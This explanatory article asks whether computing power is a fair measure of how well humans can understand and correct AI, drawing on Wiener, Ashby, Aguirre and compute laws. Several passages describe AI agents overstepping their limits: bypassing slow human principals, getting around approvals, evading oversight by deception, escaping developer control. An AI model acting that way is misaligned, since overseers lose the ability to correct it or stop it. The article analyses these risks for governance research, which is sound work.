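# Computing power as a measure of whether humans can understand and correct AI systems

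## What do computing power and control risk mean?

Computing power is the amount of arithmetic a machine can do, or has already done. It is a common measure in artificial intelligence. Developers report it, governments write it into law, and some people treat it as a rough sign of how far a system is beyond human control. They reason that a computer performing trillions of operations a second does more than any person could follow, so the more a system computes, the less anyone can supervise it.

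Computing power is used here as a proxy for control risk, the risk that people cannot understand, review or correct a system in time to prevent harm. Control risk is hard to measure because it has no natural unit, whereas anyone who knows a system's design can estimate how many operations it performs. It is hard to establish whether that number tracks the risk, partly because "control" covers several separate abilities: understanding a system's internal working, checking its results and stopping it in time. Few people who use a pocket calculator know how it finds a square root, but they can check the answer by squaring it, and they can switch the calculator off. A large number of operations need not threaten all these abilities equally.

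### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in floating-point form, as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures a rate in operations per second. One MFLOPS is a million operations per second. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to the units, summarizes the relationship as work equals rate multiplied by time, so a machine that runs at one MFLOPS for an hour does 3.6 billion FLOP.

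The abbreviations make it easy to confuse a rate of computing with an amount. Many engineers write FLOPS for the rate and FLOPs, with a small s, for the amount, and the two sound the same in speech. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, includes an example. Someone in an online chat had reasoned that the human brain uses about 10¹⁶ "flops" and that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ "flops", so GPT-3 had used ten million times more than the brain. But dividing the GPT-3 figure, which is an amount, by the brain figure, which is a rate, gives a time of ten million seconds, or roughly 100 days of one brain at work. One commenter pointed out that the fastest supercomputer of the day managed about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so GPT-3 could not have been trained at 10²³ FLOP/s.

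The slip matters because it can turn a conclusion upside down. Eighteen years of brain activity at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s comes to nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than fifty times GPT-3's training. On the chatter's own figures, then, GPT-3 had used far less computation than a person's brain does in growing up. (Estimates for the brain are uncertain by a few powers of ten, so nobody should lean on the fifty.)

Proposals for regulation use both units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives example limits of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the capacity of a computing cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster at the first limit would reach the second after about 28 hours at full speed.

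### From one MFLOPS to a data centre

The CDC 6600 of 1964, usually considered the first supercomputer, ran at about 3 million floating-point operations a second (3 MFLOPS). The Cray-1 reached 160 MFLOPS in 1976. A phone now does far more. MacRumors' *What M6 Tells Us About A20* (2026) puts the Neural Engine, the part of an iPhone's chip that handles AI work, at about 35 trillion operations a second for the three generations starting with the A17 Pro. The newer A20 Pro has twice as many Neural Engine cores, according to Notebookcheck.

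Chips for data centres are even faster. NVIDIA lists its Rubin processor, now in full production, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The largest AI data centre by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. The research group Epoch AI rates it as equal to 1.475 million of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Epoch AI assigns to one H100. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

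| Machine | Peak operations per second | In MFLOPS | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 (1964) | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 | 60-bit |
| Cray-1 (1976) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 160 | 64-bit |
| iPhone Neural Engine (A17 Pro onward) | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 35 million, if floating-point | unspecified |
| NVIDIA Rubin chip (2026) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 billion | 16-bit |
| Colossus 2 data centre (2026) | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 2.9 million billion | 8-bit |

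The number format in the last column matters because a chip can multiply short, coarse numbers much faster than long, precise ones, and AI models tolerate coarse numbers well. The same Rubin chip does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and up to 50 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, but only 33 × 10¹² at the 64 bits that scientific supercomputers use. The fastest of these rates is about 1,500 times the slowest. People in AI also apply "FLOPS" loosely to whole-number arithmetic, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion admits, and the phone figure may be an example. A computing-power figure with no number format is therefore ambiguous by a factor of hundreds, though that is far too little to explain the gap of nearly fifteen powers of ten between the first row and the last.

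### How a language model turns operations into text

Most current debate concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Stripped down, one of them works like this:

1. Software cuts the input text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of several thousand numbers.
2. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large grids of numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" ends up different after "river" than after "loan".
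3. From the final list the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the high scorers.
4. The software adds that token to the end of the text, and the model repeats the process for the next one.

The numbers in the grids are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model's internal processing is the series of numerical steps between input and output, none of which is in words. Many models also write out text while they work on a problem, called written reasoning or chain of thought. People can read this text, but the model generates it token by token through the same four steps as any other text.

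A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The factor of two is partly a convention. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that hardware usually performs the multiplication and the addition as a single instruction, and that some measuring tools count the pair as one FLOP. Epoch AI counts two, because that is the usual convention in chip specifications. Mixing the two conventions introduces a factor-of-two error.

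Only *active* parameters count. Many recent models send each token through just a part of the network, and the parameters in the idle parts cost nothing for that token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the arithmetic runs:

2 × 100 billion parameters = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 50 tokens per second = 10¹³ FLOP/s, or ten million MFLOPS

So a single conversation at 50 tokens a second would have required more than three million CDC 6600s. The rule is approximate and underestimates the computation for very long documents, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This model also uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read a prompt of 10,000 tokens before it starts to reply.

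### Training, running and peak speed

"Computing power" can mean the computation used to build a model, the computation used to run it, or the capacity of the underlying hardware. Mixing these meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about control.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to build a model, and it is fixed once training ends. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running the model, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. If the model in the example was trained on ten trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

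Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model performs when it runs, and the total grows for as long as people use the model. One conversation at 50 tokens a second would take about 19,000 years to match the training compute above, while a million simultaneous conversations would take about a week. The best-known legal threshold, the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, counts training compute, but the worry that machines will outpace people is about what they do once they are running.

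Peak speed is the hardware's upper limit. Real workloads often fall well short of it because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the chip may be idle until data arrives from memory. The phone's peak of 35 trillion operations a second is more than three times what the example conversation needs, yet the phone could not run the model, because 100 billion parameters fill 50 gigabytes even at four bits each, far more memory than a phone has. The Rubin chip has enough memory and, on paper, enough speed for 400 such conversations at once. Its rating would be the same whether it ran one model very fast or hundreds of copies at a modest pace, though these are different situations for a person trying to monitor it. Data centres raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Epoch AI warns that a single site might not serve as one training cluster, even if all its machines share a network.

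### The four steps of human control

To prevent harm from a running system, a person must observe what the system is doing, understand it well enough to see that something is wrong, decide what to do, and correct the problem while they still can.

Take a bank's automated payment system that has just let a fraudulent transfer through. An analyst has to see the transfer in an alert or a log, recognise it as fraud and not just an unusual purchase, choose to reverse it, and get the reversal through before the money is gone. Missing any one of these is enough to lose the money. The time available is the intervention window, which runs from the system's action to the point at which nobody can undo its effect. Control by this route therefore requires that

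time to observe + time to understand + time to decide + time to correct < intervention window

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes the failure in similar terms, as a speed mismatch in which harm arrives before a person can understand and react. FLOP/s does not appear in the inequality, so computing power can affect control only by shortening the window or lengthening one of the steps.

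Understanding is probably the step people most often underrate. The four steps resemble the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American military strategist John Boyd described. Designers of automated systems often borrow this loop. Manheim and Homewood object that these designers tend to neglect orienting, which held almost all of the complexity in Boyd's account. An operator with a live display and a stop button can observe the system and intervene, but may still not know when to press the button.

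Manheim and Homewood's main concern is that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" as if they were the same thing. In their scheme, control happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures, through measures such as built-in limits, sandboxes that restrict what a program can touch, and shutdown procedures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and management. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one, through measures such as audits, accident reports, appeals and legal liability. The distinction depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line is part of the control system if the line and the inspector count as one system, but oversees the line if they count as two. Manheim and Homewood insist that oversight can prevent a harm only when it triggers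 some form of control, so an alarm that leads to no response does not prevent harm.

This distinction suggests that a system can be too fast for people to follow and still be under control. A car's fuel injection works too quickly for anyone to supervise it as it runs, but engineers can control it because they know the mechanism and can build in limits beforehand. They can't build in a complete set of limits if the surroundings change or if nobody has bounded what the system may do. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control the most advanced AI systems.

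Manheim and Homewood also describe a case in which speed is not the problem. When a language model edits a large body of software, people can test the result, but watching the edits as they happen is not meaningful supervision, because even the software's own developers very often do not understand what a change will affect. Slowing the model down would not fix this by itself. Adding a person to approve each step would not fix it either if that person has neither the knowledge nor the authority to refuse. They call the result a "veneer" of human oversight.

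They suggest that organisations with no better way to quantify supervision multiply three rates: the share of a system's activity that supervision covers, the share of failures it detects within that activity, and the share of detected failures it remedies. For example, if failures are spread evenly across the activity, supervision that covers 90 per cent of the activity, detects 80 per cent of the failures there and remedies 70 per cent of those it detects will deal with about half of all failures.

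## Why would more computing power mean less human control?

In a December 1959 lecture, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued that people could lose control of a machine that works faster than they do, even if it is no more intelligent. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener granted that perhaps nobody can build a machine whose behaviour people could never understand. But they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism could no longer prevent anything. He was disputing the common assumption that a machine's makers can always step in and change its course because nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put into it.

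His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights best fitted the games it had won, and used those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but not their weights.

Wiener gave examples of the harm a delay can do. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can react. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and it nearly drowns him before his master comes home. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns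 that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

These people fail for different reasons. The driver has too little time. The apprentice knows what is wrong but cannot stop it. The factory owner has a switch and half a year to use it, but he does not know that the bottles aren't selling. The power to stop a machine is useless to someone who cannot tell when to use it. Wiener compared this lack of information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal about the position of his body, so he cannot stand up.

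### Testing the premises

Wiener did not mention operations per second. Getting from his argument to the claim that more computing power means less control takes five premises:

1. People need a more or less fixed amount of time to understand what a machine is doing.
2. A fast enough machine can do irreversible harm within that time.
3. People who do not yet understand what is happening cannot make good use of their power to stop it.
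4. Nothing that people settle in advance, such as limits or well-chosen goals, can replace correction while the machine runs.
5. More computing power makes a machine faster relative to human understanding.

Premise 1 holds for human reading and thinking, which better chips do not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. When only technology speeds up, the effect is the same as slowing down people and their institutions. In one of the paper's thought experiments, people live through all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time.

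The time a person needs to check a computer's answer depends on the question. Checking a calculator's square root, for example, takes only seconds. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) separates two problems that are easy to confuse. People may be unable to explain the systems they have built, and they may build systems faster than anyone can check them. Extra time may help only with the second problem.

Premise 2, that harm can arrive before understanding, depends on a machine's surroundings as much as on the machine. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which slow experiments set a minimum time for progress, however intelligent the system is. If a hypothetical project takes 10 hours of thinking and 90 hours of waiting for laboratory results and signatures, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from 100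 hours to just over 90. People can use those 90 hours to check what is happening. According to the paper, its proposed safeguards would miss an agent that gets around the approvals before anyone responds and acts as soon as it has control. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for a system that already has all the access it needs.

Premise 3 is too strong, because people can usefully stop a machine before they understand it if they have some signal that goes along with the harm. The factory owner could have ordered in advance that the line stop whenever the warehouse was full. Following that rule means watching one number and requires no understanding of the bottle market. Stock exchanges use a similar rule when they halt trading after prices move by a set amount. Such a rule will sometimes stop a healthy factory, and it works only if somebody has thought of the right number to watch.

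### Ashby's law of requisite variety

One rule is enough for the bottle factory because one number covers the failure that would ruin its owner. A system that can go wrong in many ways needs more. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another founder of cybernetics, worked out the minimum in 1956. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are relevant disturbances, meaning disturbances that call for different responses. More exactly, if any single response would leave different disturbances with different results, then

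number of different results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A controller who wants the same result every time therefore needs as many responses as there are disturbances.

The number of responses a helmsman needs depends on which errors matter to him. Suppose a current pushes his boat 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees off course. A rudder with six settings, one for each amount of drift, can cancel all of them. If the rudder has only two settings, which correct by 0 and 3 degrees, the boat ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees off. That is three different results (6 ÷ 2), and no other pair of settings gives fewer. But if he does not mind being one degree off in either direction, two settings that correct by 1 and 4 degrees are enough.

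Now suppose the current changes every minute, but the helmsman can move the rudder only once an hour. Over that hour the current can follow 6⁶⁰ different sequences, about 5 × 10⁴⁶, and he can respond only by choosing one of six settings and holding it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a primer on what control is and how people lose it, calls this a lack of temporal variety. Its example is a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which will fail however powerful the heater is. In this form the law supports Wiener's argument, because a slow controller has fewer possible responses in a given time.

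Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will actually do), and only effective variety helps with control. A supervisor who has the authority to stop a system at any second but looks at the screen once a day can in practice intervene only once a day.

Operations per second do not appear in the law, so it implies less about FLOP/s than one might expect. A computer that calculates digits of pi at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s passes through an enormous number of internal states, but its operator needs hardly any responses because almost none of the differences between those states matter to anyone. A small script with access to a million bank accounts does very little arithmetic but can go wrong in far more ways that matter. More computing power makes the controller's job harder only if the extra operations give the system more ways to go wrong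 that matter, or let it move between them faster.

The controller can also catch up by adding responses, perhaps with a computer of his own, or by restricting what the system can do. Neither guarantees success, because Ashby's law gives only the minimum range of responses he needs. A helmsman with six rudder settings still can't choose the right one if he can't tell how strong the current is. Chin and colleagues draw here on a later theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good controller must have a model of what it controls, which relates to Wiener's point about information.

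### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, has given the best-known recent defence of premise 4, that nothing settled in advance can replace correction during the run. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he defines meaningful human control by five properties:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand the system
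- goal modification
- boundaries on its behaviour
- the power to override its decisions
- emergency shutdown

Aguirre argues that people could not realistically have this kind of control over superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. One reason he gives is that control would be a contest against something faster and better at strategy. He also thinks that even a perfectly aligned system, whose goals matched people's own, would exceed them so far in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. Finally, he argues that competition pushes developers to delegate more and take less care. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be technically possible if developers mathematically verified their systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, but says this would require almost completely reversing current practice.

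He gives the example of a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. An eight-hour night is 400 company hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks, and a one-hour meeting with the boss takes up 50 company hours. The employees mean well, but they develop procedures that bypass the executive because the company cannot keep waiting for someone so slow and so often away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, retells the story in his newsletter (*Import AI 435*) and finds it "quite persuasive".

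Aguirre had described the employee's side a few months earlier on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025). Suppose he ran a thousand times faster than the person directing him, who has told him to invent a new fusion reactor, and he needs to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. A ten-minute wait for an answer would feel to him like about a week, so he would probably just decide for himself.

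The employee's choice can be put as a rough rule. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of waiting for an answer

In the slow executive's company, a question that takes him an hour to answer is worth asking only if it saves more than 50 hours of work on average. The faster agents work, the more work they lose by waiting for an answer, so people hear about fewer and fewer decisions even if no agent rebels. By the same rule, a fast agent still has reason to ask when it might make a serious mistake, as long as it judges the harm as its principal would.

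Aguirre attributes the loss of human control mainly to autonomy. In the podcast, he says that a system that regularly needs feedback runs at its user's speed, however much it does in between. Once it no longer needs that feedback, it can run at 50 times human speed, or 50 copies can work in parallel, and nobody can keep up.

### Slow principals and fast agents

In economics and law, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts, and slow principals routinely direct fast agents. Shareholders may meet once a year, yet they own firms that make thousands of decisions a day. A legislature passes a law that an agency then applies for years, but it keeps some control through budgets, hearings and the courts. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a shepherd who uses a dog to control a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company that offers drivers a bonus for on-time parcels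 instead of telling them how to steer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends that executives likewise set goals and constraints for AI agents, because sending every meaningful choice up an approval chain slows the company down.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "control". Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the slow executive could be in control while asleep, if the company reliably pursued his goals and he could still change them. By Aguirre's definition, he has already lost comprehensibility and probably the power to override decisions. Whether he can correct a mistake in time to prevent harm depends on whether the company can make an irreversible one overnight.

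The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks. The head of a company with 10,000 employees faces 10,000 hours of work for each hour of her own, which is 200 times Aguirre's ratio. She can manage because her employees work at the same speed she does, and so do the managers and auditors who check their work. In Aguirre's company, the only people fast enough to check the work are the employees the executive is worried about. Ordinary firms are therefore good evidence that a person can direct a very large amount of work, but much weaker evidence that a person can direct work that happens very fast.

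In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, some economists point out that research on agency problems, in which agents serve themselves at their principal's expense, has not shown that smarter agents cause larger problems, and that a few famous betrayals do not settle the matter. The other side answers that agents in politics betray their principals all the time, and that economists tend to assume institutions strong enough to detect and deter betrayal. Neither side addresses speed, so the exchange bears only indirectly on Wiener's argument.

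Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, come closer with a theoretical model of how company boards monitor chief executives. A chief executive with an AI adviser needs the directors' advice less, so has less reason to share information with them. In the model, firms respond by making their boards less independent, which restores information sharing but weakens monitoring, and fewer chief executives lose their jobs. The directors lose influence because they depend on information that the chief executive can withhold, not because anyone is short of time. It also matters a great deal which side has the AI, since some of these effects shrink when the board uses it too.

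The other major reply is that goals matter more than speed. Parents are usually much more capable than their small children, and the children are safe because their parents care about them. Aguirre himself uses this example to show that being safe is different from being in control. Wiener's own answer was similar. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

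Wiener did not think it would be easy to give a machine the right goals. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener feared that a machine which learned warfare from war games might likewise win by the games' scoring and sacrifice the country. Speed makes such mistakes more dangerous because it leaves people less time to notice them. Good goals can therefore replace later correction only to the extent that people get them right at the start, and getting them right matters more as machines get faster.

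Some people would accept this bargain. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes it too, but he knows of only one alternative that is not at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. A handover would not address Wiener's concern, because it accepts that people will be unable to correct the machine and relies on them not needing to.

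### Where computing power enters

All of this concerns how fast a system is compared with human understanding, so Premise 5, that computing power makes the difference, needs separate support. Wiener wrote four years before the CDC 6600 reached 3 MFLOPS, and the checkers program that worried him ran on a slower machine. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control through AI far below superintelligence. An owner can lose control of a system that has little computing power. The claim that more computing power generally reduces human control requires several further assumptions.

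One assumption is that developers use the extra computing power for speed. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, hardware that actually delivers 10¹³ FLOP/s can run a model with 10 billion active parameters at 500 tokens a second, one with 100 billion at 50, or one with a trillion at 5. A developer with more hardware could choose faster replies, a larger model, or more copies. A larger model may even write more slowly, while more copies leave people with more work to review.

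The argument also assumes that fast processing leads to fast action. This is true only if the system has access to whatever it acts on and does not have to wait for approval. If it must wait for a signature or a delivery, most of the extra speed has no effect outside the computer.

More computing power reduces human control only if the additional operations make the system harder to supervise, either because it can go wrong in more ways that matter or because its results are harder to judge. Often they don't. For example, a bank that runs every calculation twice and compares the answers doubles its operations and makes its errors easier to catch.

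The argument that more computing power means less human control also depends on the supervisors staying as they are. Ashby's law applies to the controller's responses as well as to the disturbances, so computing power can help supervisors too. Similarly, in Ferreira and Li's model, the board recovers some of its influence when it has its own AI.

Training compute does not set the speed at which the finished model runs, so it can affect control only through what the model is able to do. More training may produce a more capable system, which people may then find harder to follow or trust with more decisions. Aguirre relies on this assumption when he recommends limits on computing power, which he regards as the way, at least in the short term, to stop AI from advancing uncontrollably to superintelligence.

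## Which laws, proposals and risk schemes rate AI by computing power, and why?

Aguirre's case for limiting computing power is based on what models can do, and lawmakers have mostly focused on capability too. The European Union, California and New York use training compute to identify the most capable models. US export controls instead rate chips, because a government can stop other countries from getting them. Only proposals, not laws, limit computing power to keep humans in control, and most of them assume people will lose control once models become capable enough.

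### Training compute in the law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators cannot easily measure such abilities, so Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may argue that the model is an exception. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the draft recital (a passage explaining the law's purpose) that calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding benchmarks of ability, which implies that the threshold is a proxy for ability.

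California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The legislators added that less advanced models may also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that new laws may be needed then. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Distillation can produce a capable model whose own training takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

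Both states took their threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to notify the government about models above that threshold. It also set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as 10²⁰ operations per second plus networking above 100 gigabits a second. The order therefore used both an amount and a rate, which are easy to confuse. In 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gave the reporting threshold for models as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, a speed that would require about 34,000 data centres the size of Colossus 2.

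These texts include loss of control among the harms that a capable model might cause. The revoked order's examples of dangerous ability included evading human oversight by deception. SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, along with cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The EU's code of practice for the largest models lists loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But these texts use the computing figure only to select models for closer scrutiny, and nothing in them implies that a model trained with twice as many operations is twice as hard to control.

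### Export limits and the MTOPS

Governments rated computers by speed for export control long before they rated AI by computing power. They worried that a foreign military might use a fast machine to design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s the United States measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 American firms could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military ones. By 2002 the civilian limit had risen 27-fold to 190,000 MTOPS, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

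Officials repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in 1999, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit that still applied to some exports. Raising the limit also didn't stop buyers from linking many permitted computers into a cluster that no exporter could legally have sold as a single machine.

In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance:

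adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, the type found in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. Counting only 64-bit arithmetic suited scientific computing, but AI chips mostly use shorter numbers, so such a measure misses nearly everything that makes a chip like NVIDIA's Rubin useful for AI.

Since 2023 the main chip metric has been total processing performance:

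total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Exporters score a chip using whichever number format gives the highest result. NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just over the limit of 4,800. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and up to 200,000 at 4 bits. The 2022 version of the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain rate. NVIDIA sold China versions with slower links, and in 2023 the US government dropped that condition. In January 2026 the government began to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit.

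The limits on MTOPS were always precise, but the kind of machine they described changed. A figure that described a supercomputer in one year described a desktop a few years later, though people had become no less able to understand or switch off a computer that fast.

The reasons for controlling hardware are largely practical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four: inspectors can detect large clusters, sellers can refuse buyers, regulators can count chips, and few companies make them. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. These reasons explain why regulators like using computing power, but all four would hold even if it were a poor measure of risk.

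### Caps meant to keep people in control

*Taking Control* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power, to reduce the risk of human extinction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that states could use special devices on chips to prove to each other that they had trained nothing above a limit while the risk of losing control looked acute. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for hard limits on computing power so that the industry would turn to AI "that humans can understand and control".

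He later put figures on the idea in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of a long essay against building artificial general intelligence. It proposes two caps:

- 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation that goes into any output of a model, training included
- 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which an AI system runs

Aguirre proposes capping AI systems at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP/s in speed. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips, so the speed cap would correspond to about 100,000. A cluster running at that speed would reach the total cap in 116 days. When he wrote, no known system had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP.

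Besides doubting that superintelligence can be controlled, he gives practical reasons. He points out that enormous computations are the only known way to build powerful general AI. Large amounts of computing are also scarce and hard to produce, like enriched uranium, and a handful of companies dominate the supply of the chips. Governments could therefore check compliance with those companies' help, and some limits could be enforced through the chips themselves.

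The speed cap is far too high to address Wiener's worry about machines that outpace their makers. At two operations per parameter per token, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would let a model with a trillion active parameters write 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million conversations at 50 tokens a second each and more than any team of people could follow. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and a system below it could still be much too fast for people to supervise step by step. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) comes closer to addressing Wiener's worry, since it ties risk to the speed at which an AI acts as well as to its intelligence, and proposes slowing chips down while they run.

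Aguirre wants a compute limit mostly to buy time. He calls it a blunt tool, because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. As chips improve, a fixed cap will apply to ever smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips. Better algorithms may force the cap down or make it irrelevant. He cites a finding that the computation image-recognition systems needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that if the most capable AI followed the same trend, a limit would not be useful for very long.

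Other campaigners have chosen very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several proposals. Scher's would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, that of Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10²⁵, and those of Miotti and Aguirre above 10²⁷. Some of this thousandfold range reflects different aims, since a group that wants to halt progress soon will choose a lower threshold than one that wants to allow better models. But nobody has measured how much computation it takes before people lose control, so the groups have little evidence for agreeing on a number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

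| Rule or proposal | Limit | What it counts | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training | In force | Capability |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Training, including later changes | In force | Capability |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training | Takes effect January 2027 | Capability |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training | Revoked January 2025 | Capability |
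| US chip export rules | Score of 4,800 | Chip speed × bits per number | 2023 rule, eased for some chips in 2026 | Access to hardware |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training | Proposal | Human control |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Everything behind an output, and running speed | Proposal | Human control |

### Is there a control-risk scale in MFLOPS?

No published risk scheme appears to use MFLOPS to measure control risk. *Guidelines for Risk Evaluation in Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Lezzerini and Vllamasi, 2023) comes close, since its abstract calls for stricter regulation of "high-performance processing", but it sets no speed limit. It ranks risks using two methods from engineering. One multiplies a failure's probability by its severity, and the other also considers whether people can detect a warning sign before the harm occurs. Detectability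 is part of control risk, and an assessor can judge it without knowing how fast the computer is.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) includes hardware in a risk estimate. It describes a program that watches an AI system in use, estimates its risk and intervenes when the estimate gets too high. Risk here means expected harm, the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. The program divides this risk among the system's data, hardware and model. Before the system starts, the program needs a prior, an initial belief about each part. For hardware, the prior depends on factors such as operations per second, memory, the number of machines working together, how far ahead the system can plan and its budget for inference compute.

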